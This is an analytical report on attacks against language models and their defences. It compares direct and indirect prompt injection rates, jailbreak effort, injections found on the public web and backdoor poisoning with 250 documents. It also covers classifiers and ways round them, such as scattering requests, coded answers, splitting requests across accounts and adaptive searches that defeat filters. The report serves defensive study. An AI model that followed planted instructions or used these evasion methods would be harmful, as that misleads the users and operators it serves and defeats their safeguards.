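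VentureBeat writes that Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 breaks out injection results by surface, unlike other providers' cards. Outside tests give some figures for OpenAI and Google, but only for models from 2025. The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on the benchmark where Opus 4.5 reached 63%. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, 16% of the attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% of the same attacks against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

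A model can also improve against one attacker position while getting worse against another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test the company reported. In tests of coding and computer use without production safeguards, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. A single "security" score would hide the difference between resisting attacks planted in pages an agent reads and refusing users who are themselves the attackers. Anthropic released newer models in November, as described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

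### Counting hours instead of attempts

For attacks by users, the AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak, which works on a range of forbidden requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that AISI's testers found such a jailbreak in every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, they could extract forbidden information almost as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

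AISI used requests about biological misuse to compare how much effort it took to break two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first with a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Biological misuse is among the areas that providers defend most heavily. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A shop that reads a result on biological misuse should not assume that its own assistant is equally resistant to requests for a fraudulent email. Davies also reports that some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others took about five hours.

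A success rate per attempt obscures how many hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Nearly every attempt fails during the search, but once the expert has the jailbreak, nearly every request succeeds until the provider fixes the weakness. An average over both periods would depend mostly on when the tester stopped. For a criminal group, seven hours of a specialist's time is a modest expense, especially if the jailbreak works for many requests.

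A more capable model is not necessarily harder to break. AISI found, using data from the 2025 contest, that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness. A year later, Dziemian and colleagues found a similarly weak relationship that could have arisen by chance. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mainly to how much effort providers put into safeguards. It also finds that models are harder to protect when users can download the weights, because they can then remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring.

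### Do indirect attacks succeed more often?

The best-known evidence that they do comes from the 2025 contest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports these average success rates:

| What the attacker wanted | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| An agent that pursues a forbidden objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
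| A prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All categories | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Overall, indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. The average success rates for both types are above the 3.4% of all attempts that worked, apparently because the organisers divided by the number of user sessions, each of which could contain several attempts.

The gap is large, but the two columns may describe different tasks. The organisers encouraged participants to use both kinds of attack in every scenario, yet each of the five sample scenarios in the paper is labelled either direct or indirect. In one direct scenario, a medical assistant had explicit instructions never to open another patient's records. In another, participants had to make an agent overcharge for insulin and acknowledge doing so for profit. An indirect scenario asked participants to make a calendar assistant delete all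 of the user's events for 2025. The assistant was supposed to use its tool for deleting events only on request, but no rule specifically protected the calendar. Some of these goals are probably harder to achieve than others, whether the attack is direct or indirect.

In one stricter indirect scenario, a recruitment assistant was instructed to give the lowest score to any CV that asked for a high one, and participants still had to get a score of at least eight. A fair comparison would need results from pairs of scenarios with the same rules and goal.

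Indirect attacks succeeded at about three times the rate of direct attacks for prohibited content, the smallest gap of any category, and at about nine times the rate for prohibited actions, the largest. This difference suggests one possible explanation for the advantage of indirect attacks. Safety training teaches models to refuse prohibited content, which looks suspicious whoever asks for it. But an action such as deleting an appointment is ordinary if the user wants it, so the model has to work out who asked. The contest did not test this explanation.

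Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, came closer to holding the goal constant and found the opposite order. They tested whether agents running on 18 models could be made to install malware on their host computers. They put the malicious request either in a user's message or in a document the agent retrieved. The direct attack worked on 17 models (94.4%) and the document attack on 15 (83.3%), a difference of two models. These figures count models, so they don't show which attack would work more often in repeated use.

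In a third arrangement, one agent read the poisoned document and passed the instructions to a second agent, which had access to the computer. The attack worked on all 18 models, including those that had refused the same command from a user or a document. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that the models trusted other agents too readily. The operator's decision to use two agents raised the success rate above that of the direct attack, even though it gave the document's author no new access.

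The contests' indirect attacks also started with the text already in the data the agent would read, and participants could see the reply and try again. Someone who writes a real ticket has neither advantage. In the earlier example, the fraudster's ticket reached the shop's model in 4% of conversations about late orders. If the contest's 27.1% success rate applied whenever the ticket reached the model, the ticket would mislead the model in about 1.1% of those conversations, well below the 5.7% for direct attacks. With 1,000 such conversations a day, it would still mislead the model about 11 times daily without further effort from the fraudster.

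In the 2025 contest, the claim therefore holds for text that had already reached the model. This does not show that an attacker who writes a web page is more likely to succeed than a customer using a chat window. The lower success rates in the 2026 contest do not refute the claim, because that contest had no direct attacks for comparison, used newer models and usually required attackers to hide what they had done.

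Success rates for attackers who control tools are even harder to compare with the others. Dziemian and colleagues let participants fill one slot in a tool's result, which is closer to writing retrieved data than to controlling the tool. Jia and colleagues' results for deceptive tool descriptions count tool choices and leaked information, so they aren't directly comparable either.

The shop could get a more useful answer by testing its own assistant with one goal, such as getting an undeserved refund. Testers would try this through the chat, a ticket and the tracking tool, with the same number of attempts through each and the refund check on. They would record how often the text reached the model and how often money left the account. They could then repeat the test with the number of attempts each real attacker would get, which might be hundreds for a customer and one per conversation for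 someone who writes a ticket.

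## Whether inference-time attacks are the most numerous

To decide what to guard against, a shop needs to know how many attacks to expect as well as how often they succeed. Attempted attacks on models in use probably far outnumber attempted attacks on their training, which is what many people assume, but counting attempts is only one way to compare the two.

### Four meanings of volume

Volume can mean the number of attempts, the number of successes, the number of systems exposed or the amount of harm. Suppose a dishonest customer sends the shop's assistant 2,000 messages in a month and gets 20 undeserved refunds of $40 each. In the same month, someone publishes a web page with a planted instruction. It reaches 10,000 assistants, and 100 of them follow it, costing their users an average of $30 each. A third attacker gets 250 documents into the training data of a model that 50,000 applications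 use. The documents create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

| Measure | Refund messages | Planted page | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 2,000 | 1 page, or 10,000 readings | 250 documents, or 1 training run |
| Successes | 20 | 100 | 1 |
| Systems exposed | 1 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm so far | $800 | $3,000 | None until someone uses the trigger |

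The customer makes the most attempts if the page counts as one attempt, but the page's author makes the most if each reading of the page counts separately. The page also accounts for the most successful attacks and the most harm so far, while the poisoned data exposes the most systems. Each of the three could therefore be called the biggest threat by some measure.

Better security can increase the number of attempts. If each message has a 1% chance of producing a refund, a customer who stops at the first success sends 100 messages on average. If the shop halves that chance and the customer doesn't give up, the average rises to 200, and the shop records twice as many attacks for the same amount of stolen money.

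### Why running systems should attract more attempts

The argument that inference-time attacks are the most numerous has four premises. First, every deployed system must accept input. Second, trying an attack on a deployed system takes few resources and gives quick results. Third, attacks on training must wait for a training run and get past the provider's filters. Fourth, inference-time attacks are the most numerous in published counts.

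A deployed model needs input to be useful, so every deployment lets somebody supply it. That person may be an insider. For example, a tool that only a shop's accountants use, and that reads only the shop's own ledgers, may read no text from outsiders. But outsiders can often reach systems that look closed. In the EchoLeak attack, a stranger's email reached Copilot, an internal assistant. Training also needs input, and Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that much of it comes from the public web, where attackers can easily change it. However, there are far more deployments than large training runs, because one model can serve thousands of applications. The need for input at deployment is therefore good evidence about how many systems are exposed, but it doesn't show that anyone attacks them.

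Low cost is weaker evidence than it seems that inference-time attacks are the most numerous, because attacks on training data can also be cheap. Hughes and colleagues spent only a few dollars sending 100 variations of a harmful request, but publishing a web page is cheap too, whether it is meant to reach an assistant or a company collecting training data. The speed of feedback matters more. API users see results quickly, while someone who poisons training data may wait months without learning whether the provider collected it, and someone who plants a web page for an assistant to retrieve is in much the same position. Quick feedback explains why a single API user can make thousands of attempts, but it does not show that more people attack running systems than attack training data.

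Waiting for a training run takes an attacker very little effort, since a published page stays online. Customers of a fine-tuning API hardly have to wait, because they supply the data and start the job themselves. Filtering is a bigger obstacle than waiting. If one document in ten survived collection and filtering, an attacker who needed 250 documents in the training data would have to publish about 2,500. A script could produce that many, but 2,500 similar pages are easier to notice than 250. An attacker who falls well short of the required number also gets nothing, whereas a customer who sends 100 hostile messages to a deployed model may need only one to work. Attackers who want money within a month will usually prefer to attack through the chat window.

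These premises give good reason to think that API users account for most attempts. They support the claim less well for people who plant pages, so the published counts matter more for that group.

### What researchers found on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They processed about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (the server names in web addresses). They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, mostly variations on telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, and searched the pages for them.

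The search produced 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles that quote the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, labelling similar ones in groups, and confirmed 12,075 (43%). Further searches for the phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers, returned only matching pages, so they add examples but can't show how common injections are.

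| Source | What the researchers searched | Confirmed injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.2 billion addresses | 12,075 | 9,676 | 285 |
| Censys | Matching pages only | 2,771 | 1,868 | 1,700 |
| Shodan | Matching pages only | 541 | 178 | 155 |
| All three | | 15,387 | 11,722 | 2,042 |

The researchers grouped the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the total. The most common template, a request for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. The table lists the injections' apparent aims, and its rows add up to more than 15,387 because one injection can have several aims.

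| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Replace the model's task, with no clear further purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website, review or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

It is debatable how many of these injections are attacks. A blogger who tells AI companies' crawlers to go away is using an attacker's technique to protect her own work. In Common Crawl, site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections, and people who post job adverts and similar material on other companies' platforms wrote 17.6%. Only 220 injections, on 127 pages, came from comments, forum posts and other visitor contributions, the closest match to the fraudster who files a ticket with the shop.

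Even an article about prompt injection can be hard to classify. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, opens with a directive telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the article. Khodayari and colleagues counted text that functioned as an instruction to an automated model, so this directive would meet their criterion even though it is meant to prevent harm.

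Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers matched known phrases, used Gemini to check whether each one was out of place in its document, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found many pranks, such as hidden text telling assistants to change their tone. Other authors wanted to influence how AI systems summarised their pages, promote a business or keep AI agents out. On one site, the author tried to lure agents to a page that never finishes loading.

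Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some to delete files, but they were crude and mostly looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The attempts did not use the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the number of malicious cases rose by 32%. At that rate, the number would triple in a year, but two measurements are not enough to establish a trend. Google published the percentage without the counts, so the increase could have been from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600.

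Unit 42 reported more alarming examples. In December 2025 it described what it believes was the first real attempt to get a scam past an AI system that reviews adverts. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments, and it contained 24 injections meant to make the system approve it. Unit 42 knows of no case in which this has worked on a system in use. It also found a site that impersonated a betting company and included instructions to recommend it as the official one, and a script meant to make assistants buy a subscription.

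The most common intent in Unit 42's data was producing irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%). The figure for destroying data sounds worse than it is because Unit 42 grades severity by what the author wanted. It rates a one-line instruction to delete a database as critical even if no system that reads the page has a database to delete.

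The security company Forcepoint described ten more cases in April 2026. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani reports a page with step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal and another with directions for deleting what looks like a backup folder. A third page contained text requesting a secret API key and telling the assistant not to reveal "the flag". Players in hacking competitions search for hidden text called a flag, so this page may have been part of a game. Sewani writes that every case ends in a real-world action, but the examples show only what the pages contained.

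Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, thinks the reuse of templates across sites points to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found much more reuse but wrote that their data did not show coordination. Templates can also spread without coordination, since people copy jokes and protest notices from one another.

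These four reports agree, but they are not independent. Khodayari and colleagues searched the same archive as Google, using similar phrases. Unit 42 and Forcepoint both list the same site containing a payment instruction, and a request to print the word "cabbage" five million times appears in both Unit 42's report and Khodayari and colleagues' paper. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell products that block such pages, so they have a reason to emphasise the worst examples.

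### How often models followed real injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They selected 100 differently worded injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs.

| Format | Runs in which the model followed the injection | Runs that failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
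| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Page code (HTML) | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response from the server | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate was 8%, for three small models reading plain text. The researchers think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers, such as a font size of zero, which a model can see in the page code.

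The researchers warn that some of the low rates reflect pages that were too long for the model rather than resistance to the injection. This explains little of the difference, because leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only to about 1.4% for page code and 0.3% for raw responses. In six runs, the model identified the planted instruction but still followed it.

The test provides little evidence about the most dangerous injections because the models could only write summaries, not send payments or delete files. The sample also gave every distinct text the same weight, whether it appeared on one page or thousands.

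### From a count of pages to an agent's risk

The 9,676 Common Crawl pages with an injection make up about 8 in every million addresses. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would come across an injection about every 124 days. If it followed 1.1% of the injections it read, it would follow one about every 31 years. A million such agents would together come across about 8,000 a day and follow about 90 of them. These figures give a sense of scale, but they are a poor estimate of the risk to a real agent for several reasons.

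A keyword search misses any injection that doesn't use its keywords. It would have missed the EchoLeak email, which addressed its instructions to a human reader, and it would miss an invented staff reply in a support ticket, which contains no instruction. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound, partly because their search phrases may miss disguised text and injections in other languages. A skilled attacker has good reason to avoid well-known phrases, so the search probably finds jokes more reliably than serious attacks.

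The pages are also concentrated on a few hosts. The 285 hosts on Common Crawl were about 11 in every million, and five of the ten most common templates in the combined data appeared on only one or two hosts each. Most agents will never visit these sites, but an agent that does may find injections on many pages. The average of 8 in a million is therefore a poor estimate of how often either kind of agent encounters an injection.

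Many of the injections would not reach an ordinary assistant. At least 5,408 of the 12,075 in Common Crawl were in HTTP headers, which are technical details that a server sends with a page but a browser does not display. An agent that reads only the page's text does not receive them.

Agents reach pages through search results and their users' errands, not at random. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection on the 10,000 most popular domains, so an agent that kept to well-known sites would encounter injections less often than average. But some kinds of site, including job boards and shops, had higher rates even among popular domains, and people may well send agents there to apply for jobs or buy things. An attacker can also write a page that ranks highly for the searches an agent is likely to make.

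Web archives leave out most private material. Common Crawl skips pages behind a login, and Google has reserved most social media for a separate study. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the threat to applications that draw on several data sources, such as Workspace with Gemini. Emails, shared files and the shop's ticket archive do not appear in a public crawl, so the shop can learn nothing about what its customers have written from the figure of 8 in a million.

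Finally, the survey counted the pages that existed at one time, not the attacks that people launched in a given period. The researchers found archived copies from a year earlier for most of the Common Crawl pages, and 65.8% of those copies already had an injection. But a snapshot makes injections look more durable than they are, because it is more likely to catch one that lasts for years than one that disappears within a week. When the researchers reopened the pages in January 2026, about 34% of the injections in ordinary page elements were gone.

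### The case for attacks on training

Anyone who can publish a page for an assistant to read can also publish one for a provider to collect as training data. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of that data, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, the required number of documents would then grow with the model and soon become impractical.

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Every size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smallest were also trained on half and double that amount. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase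 and then gibberish, and was meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a backdoor as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The number needed hardly changed with model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

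The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

An attacker who needed 0.1% of that data would have had to supply about 155,000 documents of the same length. The result therefore removes one reason to think that large models are safe from poisoning.

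Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours, and in each setting the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. They resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, and repeated some of those tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public API.

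But the study does not show that 250 web pages are enough to corrupt a commercial model. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to get through collection or filtering, and gibberish is relatively easy to filter out. The largest model they trained from scratch is less than a fifth the size of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in Khodayari and colleagues' test. In the German experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviour. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might need far more examples.

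The pages found in the web surveys could serve both kinds of attack, because a provider may train on the same pages that an assistant reads. The template that asks for random numbers appeared on 2,722 pages, more than ten times the 250 poisoned documents in the experiment, but it has not necessarily created a backdoor. In the experiment, gibberish followed the trigger in every poisoned document, so the model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. The web pages contain the request but usually not the random numbers, so a model trained on them would mostly learn to continue the request with ordinary web text.

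Successful poisoning might also go unnoticed. Souly and colleagues note that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. A lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence of rarity for poisoning than for refund fraud, where money leaves the account. It is still some evidence, because a backdoor does most kinds of harm only when an attacker types the trigger or plants it in something the model will read, and each use is a chance to notice it. Each use is also an input to a running system, so one act of poisoning could add thousands of inference-time attacks to the count.

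### Requests, pages and what people can count

Researchers and companies can count only the attacks they can see. Providers have records of API requests, and outsiders can search the public web and scan tool marketplaces. Nobody can find poisoned training data as easily, because the text may look harmless and the behaviour it causes stays hidden until the trigger appears.

This difference in visibility could greatly distort a comparison. Suppose investigators discover half of all successful attacks on running systems but only 1% of successful attacks on training. If they reported 100 attacks on running systems and one on training, the true numbers would be about 200 and 100, a ratio of 2 to 1 rather than the reported 100 to 1. These detection rates are invented, but no published count supplies real ones. Attacks on running systems can stay hidden too. A page's author may mislead an assistant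 without anyone noticing, and no provider can watch what people do with an open model on their own computers.

Even the visible attacks are counted in different units. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude to one distillation campaign, over 15,000 times the number of pages with injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on Common Crawl. That ratio doesn't show which kind of attack is more common. Each exchange was one request and one reply, and all of them served a single purpose. A page can go unread by AI systems for years, or thousands of them can read it in a day.

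Counting how often AI systems read the pages would be fairer than counting the pages, but the surveys did not measure this. If AI systems read each of the 9,676 pages once a month, there would be about 320 readings a day. If they read each page 100 times a day, there would be almost 970,000. The second estimate is 3,000 times the first, and nobody has published the actual rate.

The number of requests also doesn't show how many people are attacking or whether they mean harm. Fewer than 2,000 people made the roughly 1.8 million attempts in the 2025 contest, all with the organisers' permission. A provider that counted every suspicious request would similarly include researchers, students and curious people along with criminals, and one person with a script could send more of those requests than a thousand others.

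Despite these problems, inference-time attacks very likely account for the most attempts. API users alone can make so many that poisoners would have to publish an enormous number of documents to match them. Inference-time attacks probably account for the most successes too, because an API user can succeed with one message, while a poisoner needs hundreds of documents and a training run for a single backdoor. That judgement is based more on how the attacks work than on the published counts, which leave out successful poisoning that nobody has noticed.

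Attacks on training could expose more systems than inference-time attacks, since one compromised model may serve every application built on it. The best-documented cases of harm come from the misuse that providers report and from compromised software packages. The web surveys show what people planted, but they do not identify anyone who lost money or data because an assistant read it.

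## Which defences work against which position

The shop has to protect its assistant without waiting for better counts of attacks. A defence that stops one attacker may not affect another. For example, closing accounts and filtering chat messages can stop a dishonest customer, but not the parcel company's driver, who has no account and sends no chat messages.

The choice also depends on who can apply each defence. Ruan and colleagues point out that training a model to resist attacks requires access to its parameters, which a shop that rents its model does not have. The shop controls the software around the model, so it can change the model's inputs and check its attempted actions.

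| Defence | Who can apply it | API users | Authors of retrieved data | Controllers of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and bans | Provider for developers, operator for end users | Yes, until the attacker gets another identity | No | Only by disconnecting the tool |
| Rate limits | Provider, operator | Slow down repeated tries | No | No |
| Detection across accounts | Provider; operator within its own application | Yes | No | No |
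| Filter on users' messages | Provider, operator | Partly | No | No |
| Filter on the model's replies | Provider, operator | Partly | For links and forbidden content, not for falsehoods | Not for data sent to the tool |
| Training the model to rank sources | Provider, or an operator with an open model | Partly, for the operator's rules | For commands, not for falsehoods | For results, not for descriptions |
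| Marking or filtering retrieved text | Operator | No | Partly | For results |
| Planning before reading untrusted text | Operator | No | For commands | For results, not for descriptions |
| Fixed checks on actions | Operator | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the check relies on the attacker's tool |
| Review and version pinning | Operator, or a user who installs tools | No | No | Yes |
| Sandboxing | Operator, or a user who installs tools | No | Limits programs that planted text starts | For code that runs locally |
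| Confirmation | User, through a dialog the operator designs | No, because the attacker is the user | Partly | Partly |

### Accounts, identities and limits

In the earlier example, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try and a 5% chance of losing the account after each failure succeeded with about 17% of accounts, so they would need about six accounts on average to succeed once. If opening an account takes only an email address, six cost almost nothing. If the provider demands an identity document that it has not seen before, and a stolen one costs $50, the attacker would spend about $300 on average. Identity checks therefore make bans more effective. But they don't help against someone with a stolen API key, because the provider has already checked the key's real owner.

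Rate limits work better against end users than against developers. Some requests Hughes and colleagues tested succeeded only after thousands of attempts. A limit of 100 messages a day would spread 10,000 attempts over 100 days, and the shop's honest customers would never reach it. A provider cannot set such a low limit for a developer whose application serves thousands of people. Attackers can get around rate limits by dividing their requests among many accounts, as in the July campaign against OpenAI's hidden reasoning, which averaged about four requests per user.

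To find such campaigns, a provider looks for features that accounts share, such as payment details, network addresses, timing and wording. One shared feature is weak evidence because many honest developers copy the same prompt from the same tutorial. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a warning sign appears on every attacker's account and 1% of honest ones. Among a million accounts, the sign would appear on 1,000 attackers' accounts and 9,990 honest ones. If a second sign were equally common and independent of the first among honest accounts, only about 100 honest accounts would show both, and 91% of the accounts with both signs would belong to attackers. An attacker can remove such signs by varying the prompts and payment cards used across accounts.

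### Classifiers for forbidden requests

An input classifier is a separate model that reads a user's request and blocks it if it looks harmful. An output classifier does the same for the reply. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) trained both kinds from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not ask for. Using a model that does not refuse, the researchers generated example requests and answers for each category, then translated, reworded and disguised them to produce more training data. The output classifier updates its judgement after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through.

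The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports. None contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five. The prototype resisted the attacks partly by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make a product nearly useless.

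Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of automatically generated jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers did not test this version, so the 95% figure does not measure how well it would resist people who study it for weeks.

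In January 2026 Anthropic published a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It reports that attackers could get past separate input and output classifiers by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model answer in coded language. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. This was harder to fool but used 50% more compute.

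To reduce compute, they added a lightweight first stage. In the final system, this is a probe that reads activations the guarded model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. The table gives the results for each design, with compute relative to the separate classifiers. A high-risk flaw is an attack that gets the guarded model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

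| Design | Computing cost | Attackers' queries | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute, since the last design uses about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their newer implementation of the separate classifiers refused only 0.073% of requests. At 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500.

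The gain in robustness is less certain because attackers found only one flaw in the final system, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work. At the rate for the separate classifiers, attackers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed some of the questions and the prizes between tests. Experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that had no probe, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

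These classifiers are suited to stopping an API user who wants something forbidden to everyone. They would not stop a customer who wants an undeserved refund, because a request like "please refund my kettle" contains nothing dangerous. A reply that passes on the fraudster's redelivery link also looks harmless.

### Teaching a model to ignore planted instructions

Refusing is a good response to a jailbreak but a poor one to an indirect injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) explains that the agent has to ignore the attacker's sentence and still use the rest of the document to finish the user's task. If the shop's assistant stopped working whenever it read a suspicious ticket, anyone who could file a ticket could shut it down.

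Providers can train models to respect the ranking of sources, and He and colleagues describe two methods. StruQ trains the model on documents that contain planted commands, so that it learns to respond as it would have without them. SecAlign uses pairs of responses, one that serves the user and one that follows the attacker, and trains the model to prefer the first. A shop that rents a model has to rely on whatever such training the provider has done.

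Ranking sources by authority can even help an attacker who controls a tool. The tracking company's tool description reaches the model among the shop's own instructions, so a model that ranks its sources perfectly would give the description more authority than the customer's message.

An operator can apply other methods without retraining. Spotlighting marks or encodes retrieved text to signal its source to the model. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text. Filters scan documents before they reach the model and remove or reject anything that looks like an instruction.

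Gao and colleagues tested their check on the authority behind each tool call against both planted documents and deceptive tool descriptions. It caught 93.4% of unauthorised calls and wrongly flagged 6.7% of legitimate ones. If one call in 1,000 were unauthorised, a million calls would produce 934 correct alarms and about 67,000 false ones, too many false alarms to block automatically or review by hand. The method also has to read the model's attention weights, so only a provider or an operator running an open model could use it.

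### When attackers adapt to the defence

Researchers often test a defence with a fixed list of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that such tests show little about how well a defence works against an attacker who knows it and adapts to it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, choosing methods to suit each one. Programs produced some of the attacks by proposing a text, scoring the result and trying again. More than 500 people in an online contest produced others.

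The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against a model trained with a version of SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. In a subset of scenarios that both people and the search program attacked, the program succeeded in 69% and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

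These attackers had advantages that depend on position. The search program received each filter's confidence score after every attempt and could use a lot of computing power. An end user might learn only that the shop had blocked a message, and someone who plants a web page learns nothing. The results are therefore a better guide to what a determined API user could do than to how often a planted page would succeed. The difference shrinks when anyone can download the filter, because the person planting the page can then test it on a copy first.

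Nasr and colleagues did not aim to measure what resources the attacks required. They still call filters "useful" for stopping unsophisticated attackers. The web surveys described earlier found mostly crude, copied injections, the kind a filter can catch.

Finding more attacks and training an agent on them does not always make it harder to hijack. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (November 20, 2026) reported on the *PIPETTE* paper, in which agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests. In that paper, He and colleagues compared two programs that generate injections, PISmith and RL-Hammer. They ran both on 560 practice tasks against each of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, and trained the models on the attacks that worked.

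PISmith found more working attacks on both models, with 7,132 compared with 4,282 on Qwen3-4B and 1,783 compared with 1,671 on Llama-8B. The researchers used two training methods. One trained the model to copy the actions it had taken when no attack was present. The other rewarded it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. They then tested each trained model with three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

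| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

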